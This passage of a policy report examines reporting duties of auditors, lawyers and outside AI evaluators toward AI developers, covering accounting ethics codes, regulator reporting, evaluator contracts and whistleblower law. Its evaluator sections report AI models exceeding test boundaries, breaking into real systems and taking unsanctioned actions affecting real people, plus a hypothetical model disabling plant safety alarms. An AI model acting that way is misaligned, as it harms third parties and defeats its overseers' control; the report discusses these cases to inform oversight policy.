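The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics for accountants worldwide. IESBA counts more than 130 jurisdictions that adopt, use or refer to the code. Since 2017 the code has included provisions on "non-compliance with laws and regulations" (NOCLAR). According to IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026), regulators had complained that auditors who suspected a crime often simply resigned, and that confidentiality kept them from telling the authorities in time.

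The provisions cover laws that directly affect material figures in the accounts, as well as other laws that may be fundamental to a company's business. The final text, IESBA's *Responding to Non-Compliance with Laws and Regulations* (2016), lists public health and safety laws as an example, so the provisions should cover a serious breach of SB 53. They apply to private companies as well as listed ones. They also bind accountants whom the company employs, so a finance chief who is a qualified accountant has their own duties.

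In version A, where the public safety statement is false, the auditor would first try to understand what happened. The auditor may consult others in confidence, and must discuss the matter with management or the board. The auditor would then advise them to correct the statement, and to tell the authorities if the law or the public interest requires it. If they respond badly, the auditor must decide whether to go further, for example by telling an authority or resigning. IESBA emphasizes that resigning does not replace the other steps. An auditor who resigns must give the next auditor the relevant facts on request, even if the client objects, unless the law forbids it. This makes it harder for a company to hide the problem by changing auditors.

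Telling an authority is optional. IESBA's first draft, in 2012, would have required auditors to do so in some cases, but the board dropped the requirement after objections. In deciding, the auditor considers how much harm the breach could do to investors, creditors, employees or the public. IESBA's examples of cases that may justify disclosure include a company whose products endanger public health or safety. The auditor also considers whether some authority could act on the report, whether the law would protect the auditor from lawsuits and retaliation, and whether anyone's physical safety would be at risk. In California, an obvious authority to tell would be the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53.

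The code lets an accountant tell an authority immediately if the accountant has reason to believe that someone is about to break a law in a way that would cause substantial harm to the public. The accountant must first consider whether to raise the matter with management or the board, but does not have to wait for their response. Suppose the auditor learns on Thursday that the company will publish the false statement and release the model on Friday. The breach is imminent, but the auditor must also believe that it *would* cause substantial harm, and a 2 percent chance of an accident may not be enough.

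Even in an emergency, the code's provisions apply only if there is a breach of law. Accountants consider harm to the public when deciding how to respond to an illegal act, but harm from a legal act does not trigger the provisions.

American accountants have less freedom to report to the authorities than the international code would give them. The AICPA's own NOCLAR provisions, which took effect in 2023, do not permit accountants to tell the authorities without the client's consent. California's accountancy regulations also forbid disclosure without the client's permission, with exceptions for cases such as subpoenas. The international code defers to local law here. As a result, a British accountant who audits Google DeepMind in London may be free to warn an authority about a breach that Anthropic's auditor in California would have to keep confidential.

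There is little evidence about how often accountants have used the permission. IESBA is reviewing how the provisions have worked and is surveying people who use them. Matching rules for those who check companies' sustainability reports take effect in December 2026.

### How hard auditors must look under ISA 250

The code mostly deals with what accountants do once they suspect a breach. ISA 250, the international auditing standard on laws and regulations, sets how hard auditors must look for one. Like the American standard AS 2405, it requires much more of auditors when a law directly determines figures in the accounts. For other laws that are fundamental to the business, auditors must question management and read any correspondence with the company's regulators.

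If the EU's AI Office had written to a developer about a serious incident, the auditor would therefore have to read the letter, but would not have to look for a test report that the company had kept to itself.

Under ISA 250 and the ethics code, an auditor who suspects a breach must determine whether the law or the code requires a report to an authority, or makes one appropriate. The auditor can still decide not to report, but only after considering the question.

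### Reporting directly to a regulator

British bank auditors have had a duty to report to the regulator since the 1990s. In 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had hidden huge losses through fraud. At the time, a bank's auditors could tell the Bank of England what they knew but did not have to. An official inquiry led by the judge Thomas Bingham recommended making this a duty, and Parliament later extended the duty to auditors of other financial firms.

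Under the current regulations, which date from 2001, an auditor must report a possible breach of the financial rules if it could matter to the regulator's decisions. The auditor must also report information that could bear on whether the firm still meets the conditions of its licence, and any reasonable belief that the firm may not survive, even if it has broken no law.

Auditors can be fined for breaching this duty. While auditing the 2016 accounts of the investment firm London Capital & Finance, PwC came to suspect that the firm might be involved in fraud but did not report this to the Financial Conduct Authority, which fined it £15 million in 2024. PwC eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate, but the regulator decided that it should have reported its suspicion anyway. London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019, after more than 11,000 people had invested about £237 million.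 The case shows that a regulator may need to hear about a company even when its auditor is willing to approve its accounts.

Article 12 of EU Regulation 537/2014 imposes a similar duty, and Britain kept the article after leaving the EU, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Report to supervisors of public-interest entities*. The duty applies to auditors of "public-interest entities", which in the EU are mainly banks, insurers and companies that are incorporated in a member state and listed on a regulated EU market. Anthropic and Alphabet are neither incorporated nor based in the EU, so their auditors don't have this duty, however many European customers the companies have.

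Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces the article in full. The auditor must promptly report information that may bring about any of the following:

- a material breach of the laws that set the conditions for authorizing the company or "specifically govern" its activities
- a material threat to, or doubt about, the company's ability to keep operating
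- an audit opinion that is adverse or qualified, or a refusal to give one.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act "specifically governs" the activities of a company that develops AI models. The article's words seem broad enough, since some of the Act's duties apply only to such developers. But the article refers repeatedly to banking and insurance laws, and its drafters probably had licensed businesses in mind. An auditor might also struggle to know where to report, because reports under the article go to the company's supervisor or, if the country so chooses, to the body that oversees auditors.

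Article 7 of the same regulation covers "irregularities", including fraud in the accounts. An auditor who reasonably suspects one must ask the company to investigate and deal with it, and must tell the national authorities if the company does not investigate. Unlike Section 10A, Article 7 does not require a material effect on the accounts. But the company can apparently avoid being reported by investigating, even if it does nothing about what it finds.

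### What British charity auditors reported

The best evidence on whether auditors obey a duty to report to a regulator comes from charities. Under the *Charities Act 2011*, an auditor in England and Wales must immediately report to the Charity Commission any matter likely to be of material significance to its powers to investigate and protect charities. The auditor may also report less serious matters likely to be relevant to the Commission's work. Both provisions apply even if no law has been broken.

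The Charity Commission's *Matters of material significance reportable to UK charity regulators* lists nine matters that auditors must always report. One is evidence that a charity's work has put the people in its care at significant risk of abuse or mistreatment, so charity auditors already have to tell a regulator about some physical dangers. They don't have to search for such evidence, but the guidance is to report when undecided. They must report even if the trustees have already done so, because trustees may leave things out.

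Another of the nine matters arises when an auditor gives anything other than a clean opinion or draws attention to certain problems in the accounts. The auditor must report this separately to the Commission, which can easily check for missing reports by looking at the accounts that charities file. The Charity Commission's *Reporting of matters of material significance by auditors* (2018) found 114 charities whose auditors should have reported between May and October 2017. Only 28 of the auditors (25 percent) had done so, and just six of their reports arrived by the day after the auditor signed the opinion. The ten largest charity audit firms did somewhat better, making eight of the 20 reports they should have made.

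These auditors had already written down the problem and only had to send it on. When the Charity Commission asked for explanations, most apologized and filed the report, according to its *Accounts monitoring review*. Some had used outdated checklists or misread the new rule's start date, while others thought the problem was too minor to report. Two auditors refused to file even after letters and phone calls, and the Commission began the process of referring them to their professional body. It also announced that in future it would refer auditors without warning if they had not reported.

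By the same months of 2020, auditors had filed 186 of 354 expected reports, or 53 percent (Davies and Woods, 2021, *Charity Commission roundup*). The reminders and the threat of discipline probably helped, but auditors had also had three more years to get used to the rule.

Nobody knows how often auditors report risks to people in a charity's care, because the Commission has no list of cases to compare with the reports. The rate could be lower than 53 percent, since an auditor must first recognize the danger. It could also be higher, because an auditor is less likely to forget signs of abuse than a form that has to be sent in.

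Some reports have been useful. ICAEW's *Charity Commission urges auditors to meet MoMS reporting requirements* mentions The Alternative Animal Sanctuary, a charity that closed in 2021 after an accounting firm alerted the Charity Commission, which took action against two of its trustees. Most reports have less dramatic results, and the Commission uses them to spot wider problems.

The Charity Commission also receives many more reports than auditors make under Section 10A, which produces fewer than ten a year. The quarterly figures in the Commission's *Casework and registrations data* (2026) add up to 358 reports in the year to March 2026, although the Commission gives the annual total as 398. They include reports by independent examiners, who check the accounts of smaller charities. One likely reason the Commission receives more reports is that charity auditors must report some routine matters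 and don't need to give the charity a chance to fix the problem first.

### The American proposal of 2023

In Release 2023-003, published on June 6, the PCAOB (2023) proposed replacing AS 2405. Auditors would have had to identify the laws whose violation could materially affect a company's accounts (Wolters Kluwer, *PCAOB issues proposal to increase auditor vigilance against fraud and other noncompliance*, 2023). They would then have had to look for signs of a breach, assess what they found, with a specialist's help if necessary, and tell management and the audit committee. Sherry (2023) emphasized in *PCAOB proposes increasing requirements for auditor vigilance* that these duties would have applied even if a breach affected the accounts only indirectly.

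For an AI developer, whether a law went on the auditor's list would have depended on the size of its penalties. If a developer earns a pre-tax profit of 20 percent of turnover, the EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would take 15 percent of that profit, three times the usual starting point for materiality. Its auditor would almost certainly have had to list the AI Act. SB 53, with its $1 million maximum penalty, would have belonged on the list only if a breach could also lose the company a lot of business.

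Under the proposal, auditors would have given audit committees more information, and directors would have decided whether to act on it. Auditors would not have had to report more to the SEC, because Section 10A sets the conditions for that reporting and the PCAOB cannot change a statute.

According to TSCPA's *PCAOB Issues Proposal on Auditor Reporting of Noncompliance* (2023), the board mainly argued that companies would fix violations sooner if auditors told them sooner, which would save investors from later fines. Supporters of the proposal could point to Wells Fargo, whose staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank's auditor, KPMG, told senators in 2016 that it had known about improper sales practices since 2013 but had concluded that they did not affect the bank's financial reporting. In 2020 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations,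 which shows that a breach can become very expensive even if it looks immaterial to an auditor. But managers at Wells Fargo already knew about the practices, so a warning from KPMG might have changed little.

The board approved the proposal by three votes to two, and both members who were certified public accountants opposed it, as Troutman Pepper noted. One of them, Duane DesParte, worried that the PCAOB was expanding audits without a full account of the costs and benefits. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents audit firms, quoted his concern in its comments, though it supported some increase in auditors' responsibilities.

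Audit firms argued that they employ accountants, who cannot judge whether a company has broken an environmental or medical law. The PCAOB answered that the firms could consult specialists. Companies replied that they would be paying for a second set of lawyers to check the work of the first. They also feared having to show auditors privileged legal advice, which people suing them could then obtain. The law firm Sidley (2023) objected that auditors would bring audit committees matters that were immaterial to the accounts and beyond many committees' expertise.

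The strength of the cost objection depends on how often the extra work would prevent a large loss. Suppose the proposal had added $1 million a year to a company's audit bill. That would be worthwhile for shareholders if the extra work gave the company at least a 1 percent chance each year of avoiding a $100 million loss. This seems plausible for a large bank, but much less so for a small manufacturer. The PCAOB could have answered much of the criticism by limiting the duty to a few laws central to each company's business and requiring auditors to read its regulators' letters, much as ISA 250 does.

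The PCAOB held a public discussion of the proposal in March 2024 and reopened it for comments. In November, after the presidential election, it announced that it would take no further action that year. The PCAOB's *Docket 051* (2023) contains the original proposal but no final rule. The proposal is unlikely to return soon, because Erica Williams, who championed it as chair, has left, and the SEC, which appointed the board's new leadership, must approve any new standard.

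### Versions A and C under the wider duties

Most of these duties do not bind the auditors of leading AI developers. The table shows what each would require if it did.

| Duty | Version A: false safety statement | Version C: known danger, no law broken |
|---|---|---|
| International ethics code and ISA 250 | Press management and the board to correct it; may then tell an authority if local law allows | Nothing |
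| British duty for banks and other financial firms | Tell the regulator if the lie could matter to the firm's licence | Nothing, unless the danger threatens the firm's licence or survival |
| EU Articles 7 and 12 | Ask the company to investigate; tell the authorities if it does not, or if the lie is a material breach of a law specific to its business | Nothing, unless the danger threatens the company's survival |
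| English charity law | Report if the lie puts the charity's funds at serious risk | Possibly report |
| PCAOB proposal | Tell management and the audit committee, even if the lie is immaterial to the accounts | Nothing |

Among the EU rules, the duty to report a threat to the company's survival comes closest to version C. An accident that killed 500 people might bankrupt a small developer, but the auditor would have only a weak argument that even a 2 percent chance of this is a "material threat". Companies with poor credit ratings often have a more than 2 percent chance of defaulting within a year, and nobody expects auditors to report all of them.

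If the developer were an English charity, its auditor would have a better case for reporting version C. The victims' claims could use up the charity's funds, and the Commission would probably want to know that trustees had accepted such a risk. But the guidance allows an auditor to raise the matter only with the charity if they think the risk to the funds is low. No leading developer is an English charity. OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit foundation, but the foundation is American.

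## What outside evaluators of AI models must report

Outside evaluators, who test models or check developers' claims about safety, are much more likely than financial auditors to notice dangerous behaviour in a model. But no law in force appears to require a private evaluator to report it to a regulator or to the people at risk, so what an evaluator may say depends mainly on its contract with the developer.

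### Who the evaluators are

The best-known private evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It began by measuring what agents can do on a computer, and now also investigates whether they might act in ways nobody intended and whether anyone would catch them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the agents these companies use internally.

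The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its own tests. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anyone can test a released model, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, and the developer cooperated in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. AISI has also relied on developers' voluntary cooperation.

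According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Most of its funding comes from foundations and individuals, but it accepts a large amount of free model use. An evaluator that charges no fee still depends on the developer, which can refuse to let it test the next model.

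Outside evaluators have helped to uncover several incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified cases in which models went beyond the boundaries of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic found a fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

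AISI published its own report that month. In nine of AISI's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it usually did at the time. An evaluator may therefore share responsibility for an incident it discovers, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. AISI published anyway, but nothing suggests a law required it to.

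### What the contracts allow evaluators to say

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. An assessor must get written approval before publishing its work. Confidential information includes the assessor's own findings and the terms of the contract. One excerpt exempts research on the publicly released version of a model. It also allows disclosures "required by law or court order" if the assessor tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

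Suppose an evaluator with this contract finds that the model in the invented case switches off alarms at a simulated chemical plant. Before the release, the evaluator can tell the developer but not the plant's owner. After the release, the evaluator can repeat the test on the public version and publish the results, but by then the plant may be using the model.

The exception for disclosures required by law would not help, because no law requires this one. A law that *permitted* evaluators to report dangers might not help either, unless it also overrode the contract. A court might refuse to enforce a promise to keep a serious danger secret, but the evaluator would find that out only after the developer had sued. A duty to report would release evaluators from their promise of secrecy, so they have more to gain from one than lawyers do.

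METR (2026) explained these limits when it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the evaluation before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it said OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it advised readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

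OpenAI has asked for at least one significant edit to an outside review. METR's (2025) review of how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models originally compared a published paper with an earlier draft, to show how the company had responded to a recommendation to set clearer criteria for its risk thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison without changing its conclusions.

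These statements are reassuring about the reports METR published. They can't show whether a developer has ever blocked a report entirely, because the public would not see such a report and the evaluator might not be free to mention it. There is no sign that this has happened to METR.

Few people would know about a blocked report. Under its confidentiality policy, METR gives information about an unreleased model only to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the model by a code name (METR, 2026). This protects the developer's secrets, but if those researchers misjudge a danger, their colleagues can't correct them.

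### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of them. METR (2026) reported in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August report on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Misalignment here means that a model has harmful aims its developer did not intend.

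The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell readers this, but not what the examples were. This is still useful, because a state attorney general who read the review would know which documents to subpoena.

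However, Anthropic had the right to redact any part of METR's review or veto it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The criticism became public because Anthropic allowed it, and a company in more serious trouble might not have.

The terms had improved by November 5, when METR published two more assessments. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

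The other assessment was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In version C, where the release is dangerous but legal, terms like these would presumably let an evaluator publish its view that the release was too risky. But if the developer redacted the test results, the plant's owner would not learn that the alarms were the problem.

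### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator with good access depends on employees to explain what it is looking at. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain what the researchers had shared.

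The researchers dispute this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

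The public facts fit either account. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a confidentiality policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from raising safety concerns.

That fear seems reasonable regardless of who is right about the dismissals. Employees who don't know what they may share will probably tell METR less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving staff who work with evaluators a written list of what they can disclose. It could also treat honest mistakes leniently, since an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement is a much safer recipient than a journalist.

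### Evaluators compared with financial auditors

| | Auditor of a listed American company | Private evaluator of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | State accountancy licence, and the firm must register with the PCAOB | None |
| Independence | Binding rules, including a ban on owning the client's shares | The evaluator's own policies, its contracts and voluntary standards |
| Access | The company must provide evidence to get the audit opinion it needs | Whatever the developer agrees to |
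| Duty to report | To management and the audit committee, and sometimes to the SEC | None in law |
| Liability | To the client, investors and regulators | To the developer for breach of contract, and occasionally to people who relied on its approval |
| Oversight | The PCAOB inspects and disciplines firms | None |

The most important differences between outside evaluators and auditors are in access and reporting. An evaluator can't withhold anything equivalent to an audit opinion, because a developer can release a model without any evaluator's approval.

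American courts have sometimes let injured people sue a private tester. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware allowed a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. Both testers were sued over products they had endorsed, so these cases give an evaluator little reason to disclose a danger it has discovered in a model it hasn't endorsed. They may even encourage evaluators to avoid clear conclusions.

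### Does any law require an evaluator to report?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require developers to use outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Members of the public may also report them, so an evaluator can too if its contract allows. New York's RAISE Act will likewise require reports from developers but not from evaluators.

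California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring yearly outside audits, but it would have made the developer responsible for sending the audit report to the Attorney General.

In 2026, Illinois appears to have become the first state to pass a law requiring leading AI developers to hire auditors. Such a law gives auditors more work and probably better access. But the duty to hire an auditor falls on the developer, and does not by itself require the auditor to warn the state of a danger.

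There is no federal requirement, but Anthropic notes that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Congress can also ask evaluators what they know. METR's president testified by invitation to a Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A subpoena would be stronger because OpenAI's contracts make an exception for disclosures required by law, which would cover the evaluator's testimony.

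The EU's Code of Practice gives evaluators' findings a more regular route to a regulator, through the developer. Developers that sign it must, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They must also include the evaluators' available reports in the safety documents they send to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and they would report to it directly.

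The EU's AI Act places reporting duties on "notified bodies", the organizations that certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric ones. If a certified system no longer meets the Act's requirements and its provider does not fix it in time, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate and tell the national authority that supervises it. The duty is mainly to report changes to the certificate, rather than the danger the system poses. It does not cover general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which need no certificate. In 2026, the EU agreed to delay most of its rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

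American food law imposes a more direct duty on auditors. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, accredited private auditors inspect foreign food producers that want certification. An auditor who discovers a condition that "could cause or contribute to a serious risk to the public health" must immediately notify the Food and Drug Administration, even if the producer has broken no law or promises to fix the problem.

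A similar rule for AI evaluators would cover version C. It would also fit the exception in OpenAI's contracts, so the evaluator could obey the law without breaking its agreement.

### Proposals for an AI auditing profession

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared 13 American audit systems, in areas from nursing homes to children's toys, to learn how audits of algorithms should work. They recommended that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. The best evidence they cite is a two-year randomized trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the companies they inspected.

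They also proposed a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, a board to oversee auditors, and a register of all audit reports. The public, or people with approved requests, could read summaries. Registration would alert regulators to the results and prevent companies from using secrecy agreements or pre-publication reviews to hide them. This comes close to a reporting duty, but it would need an added rule for urgent findings, because the regulator might not hear of a danger until the auditor had finished the report.

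*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent plan. It proposes that auditors examine a developer's whole organization, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and could not detect deliberate concealment. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors gather direct evidence over several months. The paper's rough estimate is that a second-level audit would cost $1 million or more, which is at least 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year.

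Their audits would cover unintended behaviour that could cause large-scale harm, whether or not it broke a law. The full report would go to the company's board and relevant executives, and "in some cases" to regulators. In version C, the directors already know about the danger, so the report's usefulness would depend on whether a regulator was also entitled to it.

The plan does give the auditor another way to object. The company could publish a summary of the report, along with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An auditor who thought the summary hid a serious danger could refuse to make that statement. A certificate would also become invalid if the conditions behind it changed. Either event would warn customers that something was wrong without revealing the test results, much as a lawyer's noisy withdrawal would have warned the SEC.

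Brundage and colleagues also propose an oversight body modeled on the PCAOB, accreditation for auditors, and limited legal protection for those who follow good practice. Without that protection, auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. Some of the co-authors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in a larger role for evaluators. But Brundage and colleagues warn against shallow audits and don't want developers to get broad immunity in exchange for them.

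Some evaluators think talk of auditing is premature. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardized safety claims for an auditor to check (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). She worries that outsiders would have to rely on judgments they could not examine.

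An evaluator may be unable to say whether the chance of an accident is 2 percent or 0.2 percent. This is a good reason not to make evaluators certify that a model is safe, but a weaker objection to making them report what they have seen, such as a model switching off safety alarms in several tests. A reporting duty that began with specific events like this would require much less agreement about how to measure risk.

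## Protection and rewards for lawyers and auditors who report

Lawyers and auditors who report a company's wrongdoing may lose jobs or clients. Federal and state laws let some of them sue an employer that retaliates, and the SEC pays awards to some people who bring it useful information. Most of these laws concern fraud or other violations of law, so they offer less protection and reward to someone who reports a dangerous AI model.

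### Balla v. Gambro

Roger Balla was general counsel of Gambro, which sold kidney dialysis equipment in Illinois. In July 1985 Gambro's German affiliate warned that some filters it was about to ship did not perform as their packaging stated, and that acutely ill patients might not improve on them. On Balla's advice, Gambro's president rejected the shipment. A week later the president decided to accept the shipment and sell the filters to a customer "who buys only on price". Balla heard about this from colleagues and told the president he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale. Gambro dismissed him on September 4. The next day he reported the shipment to the Food and Drug Administration, which seized the filters.

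Balla sued for retaliatory discharge, a claim open to Illinois employees whose dismissal violates a clear public policy. In *Balla v. Gambro, Inc.* (1991), a majority of the Illinois Supreme Court accepted that Gambro appeared to have retaliated against him and that no public policy mattered more than protecting people's lives and property. But it denied him a claim because he was the company's lawyer.

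The majority's main reason was that Illinois required lawyers to reveal whatever was necessary to prevent a client from causing death or serious injury. The law has to protect ordinary employees who speak up because they might otherwise stay silent to keep their jobs, but the majority thought the public was already safe when the employee was a lawyer, who has "no choice but to report". It also feared that companies would confide less in lawyers who could sue them, and it did not want a company to pay for its lawyer's obedience to professional rules.

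Justice Charles Freeman dissented, arguing that lawyers, like anyone else, may ignore or explain away a duty if fulfilling it could end their livelihood. He seems right, because a lawyer can lose their salary the same week they speak up, but faces discipline for silence only if someone finds out and acts on it. Balla went to the regulator only after Gambro had dismissed him.

Freeman also answered the concern that clients would confide less in their lawyers. He argued that a right to sue would worry only companies that went ahead after their lawyer had told them something was illegal, and he saw no reason to protect those companies. He also noted that Illinois already required lawyers to reveal clients' deadly plans to outsiders, which gives a company more reason to keep quiet than the risk of an employment suit does. The majority acknowledged that this duty might make clients hesitant to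 confide, but worried that a right to sue would make them more hesitant.

Under the majority's reasoning, a stricter duty to report oddly leaves the lawyer with less protection. If Illinois had permitted Balla to report but not required it, the majority would have lost its main argument against his claim.

The Illinois Supreme Court later extended the *Balla* rule to lawyers fired by law firms, in *Jacobson v. Knepper & Moga* (1998). Other courts have been more generous to lawyers. A New Jersey court had already allowed an in-house lawyer to sue under that state's whistleblower statute, and a federal appeals court declined to follow *Balla* in 1997, according to ACC, an association of in-house lawyers.

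California's law on suits by dismissed in-house lawyers matters most for AI developers. In *General Dynamics v. Superior Court* (1994), the state's supreme court held that in-house lawyers can sue if they were dismissed for obeying a mandatory ethics rule. Lawyers dismissed for conduct that was optional can also sue, but only if another employee could have sued over the same conduct and a statute or ethics rule permitted the lawyer to disclose the information. In either case, the lawyer must be able to prove the claim without breaching confidentiality.

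### Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress protected employees of listed companies from retaliation after learning how Enron had treated Sherron Watkins, an accountant who warned its chief executive about the false accounts. Enron asked its outside lawyers whether it could dismiss her, and they replied that neither Texas law nor any federal statute protected her, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (Moberly, 2012).

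Section 806 protects an employee who reports what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of an SEC rule, or a violation of a federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee may report to a federal agency, to Congress, or to someone at their employer who supervises them or has authority to investigate. If the employer retaliates, the employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and can win reinstatement and lost pay. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

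Anthropic's employees gained Section 806's protection when the company's shares were registered for trading in November 2026. OpenAI's employees do not have it yet. A pending registration statement is enough to bring a company under Part 205, but not under Section 806. So for about three weeks between Anthropic's filing and its listing, its securities lawyers appear to have had a federal duty to report without this protection.

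The law also covers people who work for a listed company's contractors. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress wanted to encourage outside accountants and lawyers to speak up, because Enron's had not. A law firm therefore may not dismiss an associate for telling the SEC about a client's fraud, if the disclosure was lawful. But Section 806 does not require the client to keep the firm. Section 806 also fits poorly with Part 205, which may require an outside lawyer to report to the client's audit committee. The internal reports that Section 806 lists are those made to people at the lawyer's own employer.

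Audit firms have one protection of their own, Section 10A's bar on private lawsuits over what a firm states in a formal report to the board or the SEC. The client can still replace the firm the following year.

Moberly concluded that Section 806 failed to protect whistleblowers in its first decade because officials and judges read it narrowly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 or so cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Some of the complaints must have been weak, so the high dismissal rate doesn't by itself prove that the law failed, but the dismissals over subsidiaries had nothing to do with whether the employees were telling the truth. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries explicitly.

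### Using confidential material in court

A lawyer who sues for retaliation usually has to show what they reported, and the report is usually privileged. If the company could keep the report out of evidence, Section 806 would give lawyers little protection.

Part 205 lets lawyers use their reports in a dispute over whether they complied with the rule. In *Jordan v. Sprint Nextel* (2009), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board decided that an in-house lawyer could also use such a report to prove a retaliation claim. In 2017, Lorne knew of no other Labor Department case in which Part 205 had been relevant.

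The same question arose in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad*, which went to a jury. Sanford Wadler, general counsel of Bio-Rad, a California maker of laboratory equipment, gave its audit committee a memo in February 2013 about possible bribery in China. The company's outside lawyers found no evidence of bribery, and Bio-Rad dismissed Wadler that June. When he sued, the company asked the court to exclude most of his evidence as privileged. In the 2016 ruling mentioned earlier, the judge refused and let Wadler use what he reasonably needed to prove his case.

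That evidence included a critical performance review dated before the dismissal, but computer records showed that the chief executive had created the file about a month afterward. In 2017 the jury awarded Wadler $2.96 million in lost pay and $5 million in punitive damages.

In 2019 a federal appeals court set aside the verdict under Section 806 because the trial judge had told the jury that the federal anti-bribery statute counted as an SEC rule. The court let Wadler keep the nearly $8 million under California law. The decision matters to lawyers at AI developers because it shows that a statute missing from the list in Section 806 does not count, however serious the violation. SB 53 is not on the list either, so a lawyer who reports a breach of it would have to connect the breach to fraud or rely on state law.

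### The Dodd-Frank Act and Digital Realty

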